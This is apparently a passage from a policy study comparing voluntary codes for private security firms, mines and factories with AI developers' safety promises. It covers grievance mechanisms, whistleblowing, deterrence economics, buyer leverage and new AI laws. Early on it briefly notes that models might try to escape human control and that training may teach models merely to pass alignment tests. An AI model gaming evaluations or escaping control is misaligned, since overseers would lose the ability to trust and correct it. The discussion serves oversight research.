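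In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of this is premature. Cotra points out that an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, and that researchers have neither for the question of whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather see companies publish the evidence, so that many people can argue about what it means. Cotra has since shown how that can work in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which uses METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, without the redacted material, to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

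Cotra's objection is much weaker for promises about what a company's own staff will do. An auditor with the access an employee has could check, without a theory of AI risk, whether at least 200 Anthropic employees received the unredacted risk report, or whether the company waited 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one. The work would be much like checking guards' files in Nairobi, and a second auditor could repeat a sample of the checks, as the second team did in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common pool and have someone else assign the auditors, though so far Anthropic has chosen its own.

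## Complaints, whistleblowing and remedy

People who live beside a mine see far more of its guards' conduct than an auditor who visits for a few days. A grievance mechanism lets them complain and seek a remedy. Those who run it must receive the complaint, decide whether the rules cover it, investigate, order or broker a remedy, and check later that the remedy arrived. Failure at any one of these steps can leave the complainant without a remedy.

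### A beaten farmer complains to ICoCA

Suppose a guard employed by an ICoCA member beats a farmer who has climbed a mine's fence, and the farmer's cousin complains to the association. ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020) requires the complaint to name the company, give the place and date, describe what the guard did, and include a statement that the account is true. The complaint can keep the farmer anonymous by referring to a "local landowner", provided the cousin supplies contact details and explains separately why the farmer fears reprisals. If something is missing, ICoCA's staff return the complaint with a note on what to correct.

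The staff then check whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, could break the Code. ICoCA's articles also require an allegation of harm to a particular person and exclude purely contractual or personnel disputes. A beating passes both tests, but it is probably also a crime. In that case the staff direct the farmer to a competent police or judicial authority and stop work on the complaint until the board decides whether to refer the case for prosecution. ICoCA therefore pauses the most serious complaints first, and the referral may help little where the local police also protect the mine.

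If the complaint goes ahead, the staff mainly examine the company's own complaints procedure. A handbook from DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, lists what the Code requires of this procedure. The company must explain on its website who can complain, how, and in which languages. It must investigate, protect the complainant from retaliation, and pay adequate compensation for the damage. When researchers looked at 34 certified companies in 2021, seven had no complaints procedure that the public could find.

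If the company's procedure looks adequate, ICoCA has 30 days to tell the farmer about it and about alternatives such as the courts. If it looks inadequate, the board can recommend that the company fix it. Within 60 days the farmer can then choose ICoCA's good offices (its staff help the two sides talk), an outside mediator or another procedure. ICoCA can extend both deadlines.

These steps don't require ICoCA to decide whether the guard beat the farmer. It can pass the matter to its monitoring staff, who may visit the site, but they check whether the company follows the Code, not what it owes the farmer. The board may also treat a complaint as dealt with once the two sides have taken it to a procedure that *may* offer a remedy, so the file can close before the farmer has received anything.

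ICoCA cannot order a company to pay, but it can suspend or expel one that refuses to cooperate or to fix its complaints procedure. ICoCA (2023) recorded five terminations in 2022, one of them for failure to cooperate in good faith, but did not say whether a complaint had led to it.

Everyone involved in a complaint to ICoCA must promise in writing to keep the case confidential. The public register may contain only the date, the company's name, the type of violation alleged and how the case ended. But in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, Harrison and Wielga (2023) looked for records of complaints to ICoCA and found no public information about any. Secrecy can protect complainants from retaliation, but it also prevents people considering a complaint from finding out whether earlier ones did any good.

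### What nine complaints a year can mean

For 2025, ICoCA reported nine complaints and seven active compliance concerns, its term for possible breaches it is following up. It refused another nine complaints because they were about bodies other than private security companies. The association had 177 companies working in 106 countries and territories, so there was about one complaint for every twenty companies, not counting those it refused.

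Earlier figures were lower still. ICoCA counted 43 complaints by the end of 2022, only four of which alleged a violation of the Code. All four arrived that year, so by ICoCA's count none of the 38 complaints from earlier years alleged a violation. Many of those concerned matters such as unpaid wages. By the end of 2024 ICoCA had received 48 complaints, ten of which alleged a violation. These totals seem to include complaints about outsiders, so the comparable figure for 2025 might be 18 instead of nine.

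A low number of complaints could mean that the guards behave well or that few people know they can complain. Someone whom a guard has hit may recognise the logo on the uniform, but would still have to find out that the company belongs to an association in Switzerland. According to ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint*, its staff speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a civil society member to help with other languages. More member companies operate in Iraq than in any other country, and few Iraqis speak any of those five languages at home.

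Or people may know about the channel but not trust it. A villager who depends on the mine for work has a lot to lose by complaining, and there is no published case of a complainant to ICoCA gaining anything.

Other schemes offer some evidence that the number of complaints depends more on publicity than on the amount of abuse. The Fair Wear Foundation, which covers clothing factories, posts complaint handlers' phone numbers on factory walls, and the handlers answer in local languages. Harrison and Wielga counted 433 human rights complaints to the foundation. The Bangladesh Accord, a factory safety agreement, handed out booklets with its number at meetings for all workers and received 2,027 complaints in about five years. Bonsucro, which certifies sugar, received one in roughly a decade, although the sugar industry is notorious for abusing field workers and displacing communities.

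A rise in ICoCA's complaint count is therefore more likely to mean that more people know they can complain than that guards are behaving worse. ICoCA's European-funded project to train local groups in documenting abuses should help test whether good behaviour explains the low count. That explanation will be implausible if those groups record many cases in Iraq or Nigeria while complaints to Geneva stay in single figures.

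### The Voluntary Principles and Kimberley

Until recently, only members of the oil and mining code could use its complaints procedure. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation Criteria* (2021) let a member government, company or campaign group object to another member's "sustained lack of efforts" to carry out the Principles. An injured villager had to persuade a member to take up the case. That member had to try direct talks, then write to the steering committee. The accused member had 30 days to reply, the committee had 60 days to refer the matter, and formal consultations could take six months. Whatever the outcome, the complaining member could then take the case to the annual plenary, which could expel the accused member. Members also accepted that nobody was to use a failure to follow the Principles to support a legal claim against them.

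The membership rules that the Voluntary Principles Initiative approved in December 2025 no longer contain this procedure. The current procedure, in the Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), gives the board far more discretion. The board decides whether an allegation is credible and significant enough to act on. If so, it consults whomever it thinks appropriate, then either works out a correction plan with the accused member or recommends termination to the plenary. Grounds for termination include knowingly giving false information and a serious or sustained unwillingness to implement the Principles. The process has no fixed deadlines, and the member that complained no longer has a stated right to go to the plenary. The duty of confidentiality never expires, even for members that leave.

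Since 1 January 2026, every company and campaign group in the initiative has had to offer a complaints channel to people whose rights its work affects. Governments have to publicise other channels, such as the OECD's National Contact Points, which are government offices that mediate in complaints about multinational companies. The farmer in the example could now complain to the mining company as well as to the guard's employer. But each would have an interest in the complaint it was judging, and the initiative sends nobody to check whether the channels work.

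Injured diamond miners have less recourse. Harrison and Wielga count the Kimberley Process among the schemes with some form of grievance mechanism, but they found no public evidence that anyone had filed a claim. Even a working mechanism would not have helped the miners whom soldiers beat at Marange, because the beatings did not break any Kimberley rule.

### Where complainants got a remedy

Many schemes have no grievance mechanism. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that studies multi-stakeholder codes, found that almost a third of 40 initiatives had none. Harrison and Wielga found a mechanism at only 18 of the 45 initiatives in a database they consulted in 2019. They counted only channels that people harmed could use and that could lead to a ruling and a remedy, which may explain why they found proportionally fewer.

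Further searching brought their total to 26 mechanisms, but 20 of these published nothing about any complaint. For the remaining six, the researchers logged every human rights complaint on record up to 2020 or 2021 and interviewed staff. Where they could identify the complainants, they also asked whether the promised remedy had arrived.

| Scheme | Whom complaints are against | Complaints | Decided | Scheme found a violation and reported a remedy |
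|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil | Members | 39 | 27 | 1 |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Members | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Bonsucro (sugar) | Members | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair Labor Association (clothing) | Members' suppliers | 66 | 41 | 17 |
| Fair Wear Foundation (clothing) | Members' suppliers | 433 | 362 | 206 |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing) | Members' suppliers | 2,027 | 711 | 410 |

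The remaining complaints were out of scope or ended in a private settlement, whose terms the schemes seldom disclosed.

Harrison and Wielga attribute the split to the schemes' different power over the companies accused. The clothing schemes' members are brands, and a factory that ignores a ruling risks losing their orders. In palm oil and forestry the accused company is itself a member, and the worst the scheme can do is expel it. Expulsion removes the company from the scheme but gives the complainant no remedy. Complainants won 11 palm oil cases. In two the company resigned, in two it sold the disputed plantation to a non-member, and in two the scheme suspended it. In another case, villagers complained in 2012 that Golden Veroleum was expanding onto their land without consent. The scheme upheld their complaint in 2016, but years later the company had still done nothing to put it right. The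 Forest Stewardship Council expelled the company in all six cases that complainants won, though it later readmitted one that had changed its practices.

Other differences between the schemes complicate the comparison. Clothing workers mostly complained about wages and dismissals, which a factory can settle with money or a job, while the other three schemes dealt mainly with land. A company will fight much harder over a plantation than over a month's pay. The Accord also bound its brands by an enforceable contract, so it was not purely voluntary. Even so, buying power is a convincing explanation for much of the difference, because the three clothing schemes had no other obvious way to put pressure on the factories.

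A reported remedy could also be partial or short-lived. When a Guatemalan factory closed, it reportedly paid its workers less than a tenth of what it owed them. Pressure through the Fair Labor Association and a workers' rights group raised the total to nearly half, but the workers received nothing for the months they had waited. In the Dominican Republic, a factory rehired six workers it had fired for trying to form a union. Within a year the union complained again, because the factory was still hostile to it. A researcher who visited just after the rehiring would have recorded a success. Harrison and Wielga concluded that they could not say with confidence whether any single remedy had been effective.

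ICoCA's design is weaker because it handles complaints against its own members. But the companies and governments that hire security firms have much the same leverage over them as a clothing brand has over a factory. ICoCA's procedure mentions clients only as possibly having another complaints channel.

### Why the UN's criteria did not help

The usual advice for improving a grievance mechanism comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011. According to Principle 31, a mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. Under the Voluntary Principles' new requirement, members must base their complaints channels on Principle 31.

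Three of the six schemes (Bonsucro, Fair Wear and the palm oil roundtable) said they had reformed their complaint mechanisms to match these criteria. Bonsucro's reformed mechanism had enough funding to judge only three complaints a year, though its industry has plantations around the world. Nobody checks these claims, so a scheme can say it matches the criteria without becoming accessible in practice.

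The palm oil roundtable scores among the best schemes on the UN criteria. It published its cases in detail and followed a predictable procedure, but only one complainant in 39 got a remedy. Better checking would not have fixed this. The criteria mostly describe a fair hearing and leave out whether anyone can make the losing company act. Fair Wear followed the same criteria and did far better, but it also had the brands' backing.

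### What employees of AI developers can report

Employees are usually the first to know that a company has broken a safety commitment. A user notices when a chatbot gives dangerous advice but cannot tell whether its developer skipped a promised test. Outside testers see more than users do, but they depend on the developer for access.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate.

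That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reported that they wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside organisations. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

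In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The policy offers a reporting line, confidentiality and a ban on retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises it for giving few details of how it protects staff, and for routing reports through the legal team that would defend the company against them. As in the farmer's case, the accused party handles the complaint.

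Other companies were slow to follow. In July 2025 AIWI (2025), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic later released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but even after that AIWI listed the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished.

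A published whistleblowing policy can still be a poor one. In its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Google 4.9 out of ten, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. OpenAI scored 3 for the range of people its policy protects, while Google and Anthropic each scored 10. The institute scored written policies, so these figures don't measure how companies treated people who used their reporting channels. No developer is known to publish even the kind of annual count that ICoCA does.

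Two disputes in 2026 suggest why staff might hesitate. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In October Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited further firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-policing. Koch founded AIWI and is campaigning for a law, so this is one side's reading of events. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the January case because no independent body is responsible for investigating it and publishing the findings.

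Some employees go to the press instead. In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. A reporter can make such fears public but cannot test an unreleased model or make a company delay it.

### Complaining before anyone is hurt

The thresholds in AI safety frameworks concern disasters that have not happened, so requiring complainants to have suffered harm would exclude nearly every worthwhile complaint. ICoCA's texts conflict on whether a complaint must allege harm. Its website invites complaints from anyone who has reason to believe that a violation is about to occur, and its *Interpretative Guidance* (2020) quotes a passage of the Code that requires companies to accept such reports. Under the articles, however, staff must not consider a complaint unless it alleges harm.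 ICoCA might therefore have to reject a warning that a company would have to accept, such as one from a villager who overheard guards planning a beating.

Under ICoCA's monitoring rules, the director can start a field review before anyone has been injured, either because the available information points to a risk or because any member of the association asks for one. A campaign group that belongs to ICoCA can therefore request a review on behalf of people who do not yet know they are in danger.

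The palm oil scheme's only remedy was also preventive. A community complained that Equatorial Palm Oil was about to expand onto its land. The company stopped at the boundary, mapped it jointly with the villagers and promised not to cross it without their consent, though they later accused the company of trying to evade the promise. The villagers could complain before the harm was done because they could show that a particular piece of land was theirs. People whom a future AI model might help someone to poison could not do the same, because they have no way of knowing that they would be the victims.

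For AI, it would make more sense to ask complainants for evidence of a broken promise than of an injury. An employee or outside evaluator who had seen a company skip a test required by its framework would qualify. The remedy would be to run the test, hold the model back until the results were in, and correct any false public statement. Neither the complaint nor the remedy would require agreement on how likely a disaster is.

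The Seoul commitments created no body to receive complaints. METR notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, covers whistleblower protection. Anthropic's reporting channel comes closest to what is needed, because it accepts reports about breaches of a voluntary policy as well as of the law. But that policy does not yet include the 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next, so the channel might not cover an employee's report that colleagues had ignored the wait.

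## Buyers, trade bans and laws behind the voluntary codes

Clothing factories often obeyed rulings against them because the brands that bought their clothes could take their orders elsewhere. ICoCA doesn't buy security services, so a security company it expels suffers only if a client, a lender or a government then treats the company differently. An AI developer that breaks a voluntary promise is in much the same position, so much depends on who backs the promise and what they can withdraw from the developer.

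### Voluntary codes as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Members pay to produce something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air. In return they get a "club good", a benefit that the club can withhold from non-members and that one member can use without leaving less for the others. This is usually the use of the programme's good name.

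To follow a voluntary code, a private security company might pay for a week's training on when not to shoot at an approaching car. Drivers benefit from the training without paying for it, but the company benefits only if it can cite its ICoCA membership in a bid and a client prefers it for that reason.

A client cannot watch a company train its staff, so it relies on the badge that shows the company has joined the code. But a member can skip the training and keep the badge, and if enough members do so, the badge becomes worthless to all of them. Potoski and Prakash list three tools against such cheating: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. All three cost money, and stricter rules discourage companies from joining, which can reduce a programme's total effect. For example, halving pollution at ten factories achieves less than cutting it by a tenth at a hundred factories of the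 same size.

Clients can also undermine a voluntary code. A mining company may praise responsible security and then hire the cheapest guards, leaving other clients to pay for higher standards. If clients punish security companies for staying out but don't reward them for joining, managers may see membership as just another fee.

Some companies break rules without weighing the gains. Potoski and Prakash note that small firms often lack the staff or knowledge to comply. If a firm doesn't know how to run background checks, expelling it won't teach it how.

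The evidence on environmental clubs is mixed. ISO 14001, an audited standard for managing a company's environmental effects, seems to have modestly improved performance in several countries. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of about 3,700 US facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. A study from 2000 found no discernible effect from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which did not yet require outside audits. The comparison suggests that audits help but doesn't prove it, because the two programmes also had different members and rules. Researchers also struggle to establish what a factory would have done if it had never joined.

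### When keeping a promise pays

The economics of deterrence reduces a member's choice to one line. A company that cares only about money complies when

c < p × L

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone finds a breach and punishes it, and L is the value of the standing the company would then lose. A company that cheats saves c but loses L with probability p, so it loses p × L on average.

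A hypothetical security company would spend $200,000 a year on vetting and training. It earns $1.2 million a year in profit from clients who insist on ICoCA membership, and it has a 25% chance of losing that membership if it cheats.

| Invented case | c | p | L | p × L | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | 25% | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| ICoCA punishes half as many breaches | $200,000 | 12.5% | $1.2 million | $150,000 | No |
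| Half the business no longer depends on membership | $200,000 | 25% | $600,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Half as many punishments, but training costs half as much | $100,000 | 12.5% | $1.2 million | $150,000 | Yes |

Halving p weakens a code as much as halving L. Even a code with excellent auditors fails if no client cares about the results, and strong interest from clients can't save a code that has no auditors.

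The chance p is the chance that a breach is discovered multiplied by the chance that it is punished once discovered. If ICoCA found half of all breaches and acted on half of those, p would be 25%. Each time ICoCA postponed its certification deadline, it gave companies a reason to lower their estimate of the chance that a discovered breach would be punished.

Mistaken punishments also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose an honest company has a 10% chance of losing its membership because of a false complaint or a careless audit. Complying then lowers the risk only from 25% to 10%. That 15-point difference is worth $180,000, which is less than the training costs. In general, the condition becomes c < (p − q) × L, where q is the chance of punishing a company that did nothing wrong.

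Penalties for the same misconduct can differ greatly. In 2016 Omar Mateen, an off-duty guard employed by the security company G4S, killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. ICoCA reports that G4S shares fell by as much as 7.5%, reducing the company's value by about $280 million. Florida later fined G4S $151,400 because its forms named a psychologist, who no longer practised, as the screener of Mateen and more than 1,500 other employees. The fine came to about $100 a form, quite possibly less than a proper screening would have cost. The market loss was nearly two thousand times larger, but investors were reacting to the massacre and would probably never have noticed the forms without it.

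### The State Department's guard contracts

The US State Department is the clearest case of a buyer raising L. It hires private guards for its diplomats under its Worldwide Protective Services programme. In 2013 it announced that bidders for the next contract would need to belong to ICoCA, provided that the association made progress and attracted enough of the industry.

A bidder must supply a letter from ICoCA confirming that the bidder is a member in good standing and is not suspended or expelled. The 2020 tender also required every company in a bidding team to be a member and comply with the PSC.1 standard, and any subcontractor providing security services to be a member. This stops a reputable firm from winning the contract and passing the dangerous routes to a cheaper firm outside the Code.

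The department's enforcement is harder to judge. ICoCA writes that four earlier contractors, including DynCorp, did not get new contracts because they had not joined, but it cites no department decision giving this reason. It also writes that Sallyport and Acuity have been certified since 2022, although the current contract period began in December 2021. It states in one place that none of the winners belonged when they got their contracts, and in another that four of them had been members for more than five years. If some firms won without the letter, the department either waived its rule or accepted a promise to join. Still, a firm that joins late to keep a contract has joined because of the buyer.

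The department also raises p itself. Its agents supervise the guards, who complete 164 hours of approved instruction before deploying. The US Defense Department made a weaker promise in 2014, when it said it would treat membership as a sign of compliance in its purchasing decisions.

### Switzerland's law on security work abroad

Switzerland turned part of the private security code into law. Since September 2015, companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland have had to declare each activity to the foreign ministry in advance. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) aims to protect Swiss security, foreign policy and neutrality, as well as respect for international law. It bans direct participation in hostilities and services connected with serious human rights violations. It also requires companies to sign the International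 Code of Conduct, which is voluntary elsewhere.

The ministry has rarely refused an operation. An early critique, foraus' *May private security companies violate human rights a little bit?*, counted one refusal among about 400 operations. The ministry issued its first ban about a year after the law took effect, against a firm that planned to train foreign soldiers and give armed forces logistical support. According to Swissinfo's *First overseas ban for Swiss-based private security firm*, the ministry did not disclose the firm's name or the reasons for the ban. In June 2019 the ministry ordered the aircraft maker Pilatus to stop supporting military training planes in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Pilatus went to court.

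Reviews have since become rare. Companies filed 450 declarations in 2017, as Swissinfo's *Swiss private security industry is booming abroad* reported, and the foreign ministry (FDFA) opened 18 reviews. In 2025 the ministry received 82 declarations and opened one review, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It prohibited nothing in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Declarations fell partly because the government narrowed the definitions of military support in 2021 and of intelligence work in 2025.

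The low number of refusals might mean that companies no longer propose forbidden work, or that the test is easy to pass. The foraus critique leans towards the second explanation. It notes that the Act prohibits involvement only in serious human rights violations, while the Code tells companies to respect human rights in general. The ministry also judges plans, and a bodyguard job that looks harmless in a firm's plan can go badly wrong later.

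Under the law, companies that fail to declare their activities risk prosecution, a threat ICoCA has never been able to make. A criminal complaint from 2023 led to a sanction against one person for failing to declare an activity. The ministry filed two more complaints in 2025, one of them also over possible participation in hostilities.

Switzerland also buys private security. Its embassies in places it classes as complex environments may hire only ICoCA members, and the FDFA reports that this has persuaded some local companies to join.

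### Corporate clients and their tenders

Mining companies, aid agencies and banks could apply the same pressure. ICoCA's guide for clients, *Private Security Services* (2021), includes a sentence they can paste into a tender, requiring the bidder to be a member or affiliate in good standing and to confirm that it complies with the Code. Where no such company exists, the guide suggests that the client require its security firm to work towards affiliate status during the contract.

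The clause sets a low bar because it admits affiliates. A client that wants outside audits has to ask specifically for a certified company. A tougher clause would probably lead at least those affiliates whose clients have never asked for more than affiliation to seek certification.

The guide tells clients that hiring ICoCA companies places much of the work of checking human rights risks on ICoCA. This is a good selling point, but it is worrying because guards may face less scrutiny than before if each client relies on ICoCA and relaxes its own checks. ICoCA's visits can be brief, as at North Mara, and unlike clients, it does not have people at the site every day.

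Buyers who choose on price work against all of this. The guide warns that clients who choose on cost alone get exhausted guards who work twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week, for very little pay. A client that asks for membership but awards the contract to the lowest bidder raises L in the condition above while making c harder to afford.

### Kimberley's closed market

The Kimberley Process relies on customs officers rather than ethical buyers, because national laws require its members to trade rough diamonds only with each other. Under the US Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, for example, a person who deliberately imported diamonds outside the scheme faced up to ten years in prison. Trade rules normally prevent countries from banning each other's goods, so members of the World Trade Organization granted a waiver the same year.

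This makes L unusually large for dealers as well as governments, because a dealer without a certificate has no legal buyer in any participating country. When a parcel has no certificate, p is also high, because a customs officer can see at once that it is missing. It is much lower when a parcel has a genuine certificate but a falsely stated origin.

For governments, p also depends on politics, and it is close to zero for a large producer with one loyal ally, because that ally can use its veto. The expected loss is then small even if L is enormous, which helps to explain why a threat that worked on the Republic of Congo does not worry Russia.

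Governments that wanted to punish Russia acted outside the Kimberley scheme. From January 2024 the G7 countries and the European Union banned imports of Russian diamonds, and they later extended the ban to Russian stones cut and polished in other countries. They imposed these bans under sanctions law, so they didn't need agreement from other Kimberley participants. Russia can still sell its diamonds to countries that haven't banned them.

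### Lenders and the Voluntary Principles

No market is closed to companies outside the Voluntary Principles. Refineries blend crude oil from many fields, and few motorists know whose soldiers guarded the wells their fuel came from. A company that lost its membership could still sell the same oil to the same customers.

Lenders come closest to filling the gap. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, requires borrowers to assess the risks that their guards pose to local people and to investigate allegations of abuse. Its guidance refers them to the Voluntary Principles. Many commercial banks apply the same standards to large projects under an agreement called the Equator Principles. MIGA, the group's insurer, wrote its guide to the Voluntary Principles for companies whose projects it insures. BP and its partners also included the Principles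 in the security arrangements for the pipeline that carries Caspian oil through Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey.

A loan condition can constrain a company more than a pledge does, because the lender can withhold the next payment. The lender has less leverage once the borrower has the money, and none once the borrower has repaid the loan. The condition also applies to borrowers that never joined the Voluntary Principles. A bank may therefore enforce some of the Principles' text without making membership more valuable, so the threat of expulsion remains as weak as before.

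### What AI law now requires

AI developers first made their promises without any of this support, but laws have begun to provide some. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they carry out their framework.

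New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, signatories must assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models and in many cases bring in outside evaluators.

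| Law | Main safety duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
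| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole European code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first 26 signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but it has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

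Easier treatment by a regulator is a classic club benefit. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut toxic emissions. The agency had not promised members any favours, but inspection rates fell by 6.6% for companies that joined and rose by 8% for those that didn't.

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €50 million by holding back a model for six weeks (both figures are invented). The largest EU fine would be €600 million, so the delay would cost less than the expected fine if the chance of receiving that fine were above about 8%. Under SB 53, the largest fine for one violation would be only about a fiftieth of the cost of the delay, so it would not justify the delay by itself even if punishment were certain. A finding by California's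 attorney general might also drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so L includes more than the fine.

SB 53 leaves developers another way to avoid their commitments. The Swiss government wrote the rules for Swiss security firms, but under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework. A company that finds a promise too expensive can rewrite it, publish its reasons and obey the new version. The law penalizes breaking a promise but lets the company make the promise easier to keep, which could even encourage vaguer frameworks. It does prevent a company from claiming to follow one policy while following another.

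Developers have little enforcement history from which to estimate p. California's law is less than a year old, New York's is not yet in force, and the Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gives companies some reason to doubt those laws will last.

### The consumer regulator and the nonprofits' lawsuit

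Older laws can also apply to voluntary promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

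A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation. It raises p, because the agency can compel a company to hand over records that METR could see only by invitation. L is less certain, because in a first deception case the FTC usually seeks an order to change the practice, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

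Under deception law, the more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is to prove that it misled people. A rival that promises only to "take safety seriously" runs much less risk. SB 53 partly corrects this imbalance by requiring all large developers to publish a framework.

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen tried a much broader approach, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want the court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

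The plaintiffs do not need to show that anyone broke a safety framework, because they object to the development itself. But private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the catastrophe has not happened. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry that lawmakers have chosen to regulate. If the suit succeeded, the companies would lose far more than they would from any of the new fines. Even if it fails, company lawyers may advise executives to say less about the dangers they see.

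### The Pentagon's penalty for keeping limits

The State Department used its buying power to reward companies that accepted limits, but in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power against a company that refused to drop its limits.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Although Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the defence department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In late 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

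On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke a law that would force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The formal designation followed in March. It was the first designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

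The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might change or disable its product during a war. It cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, the company's control over how it trains Claude, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The department's underlying position was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

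This argument has some merit. A general who plans around a system needs to know what it will do, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. But an ordinary buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms buys elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

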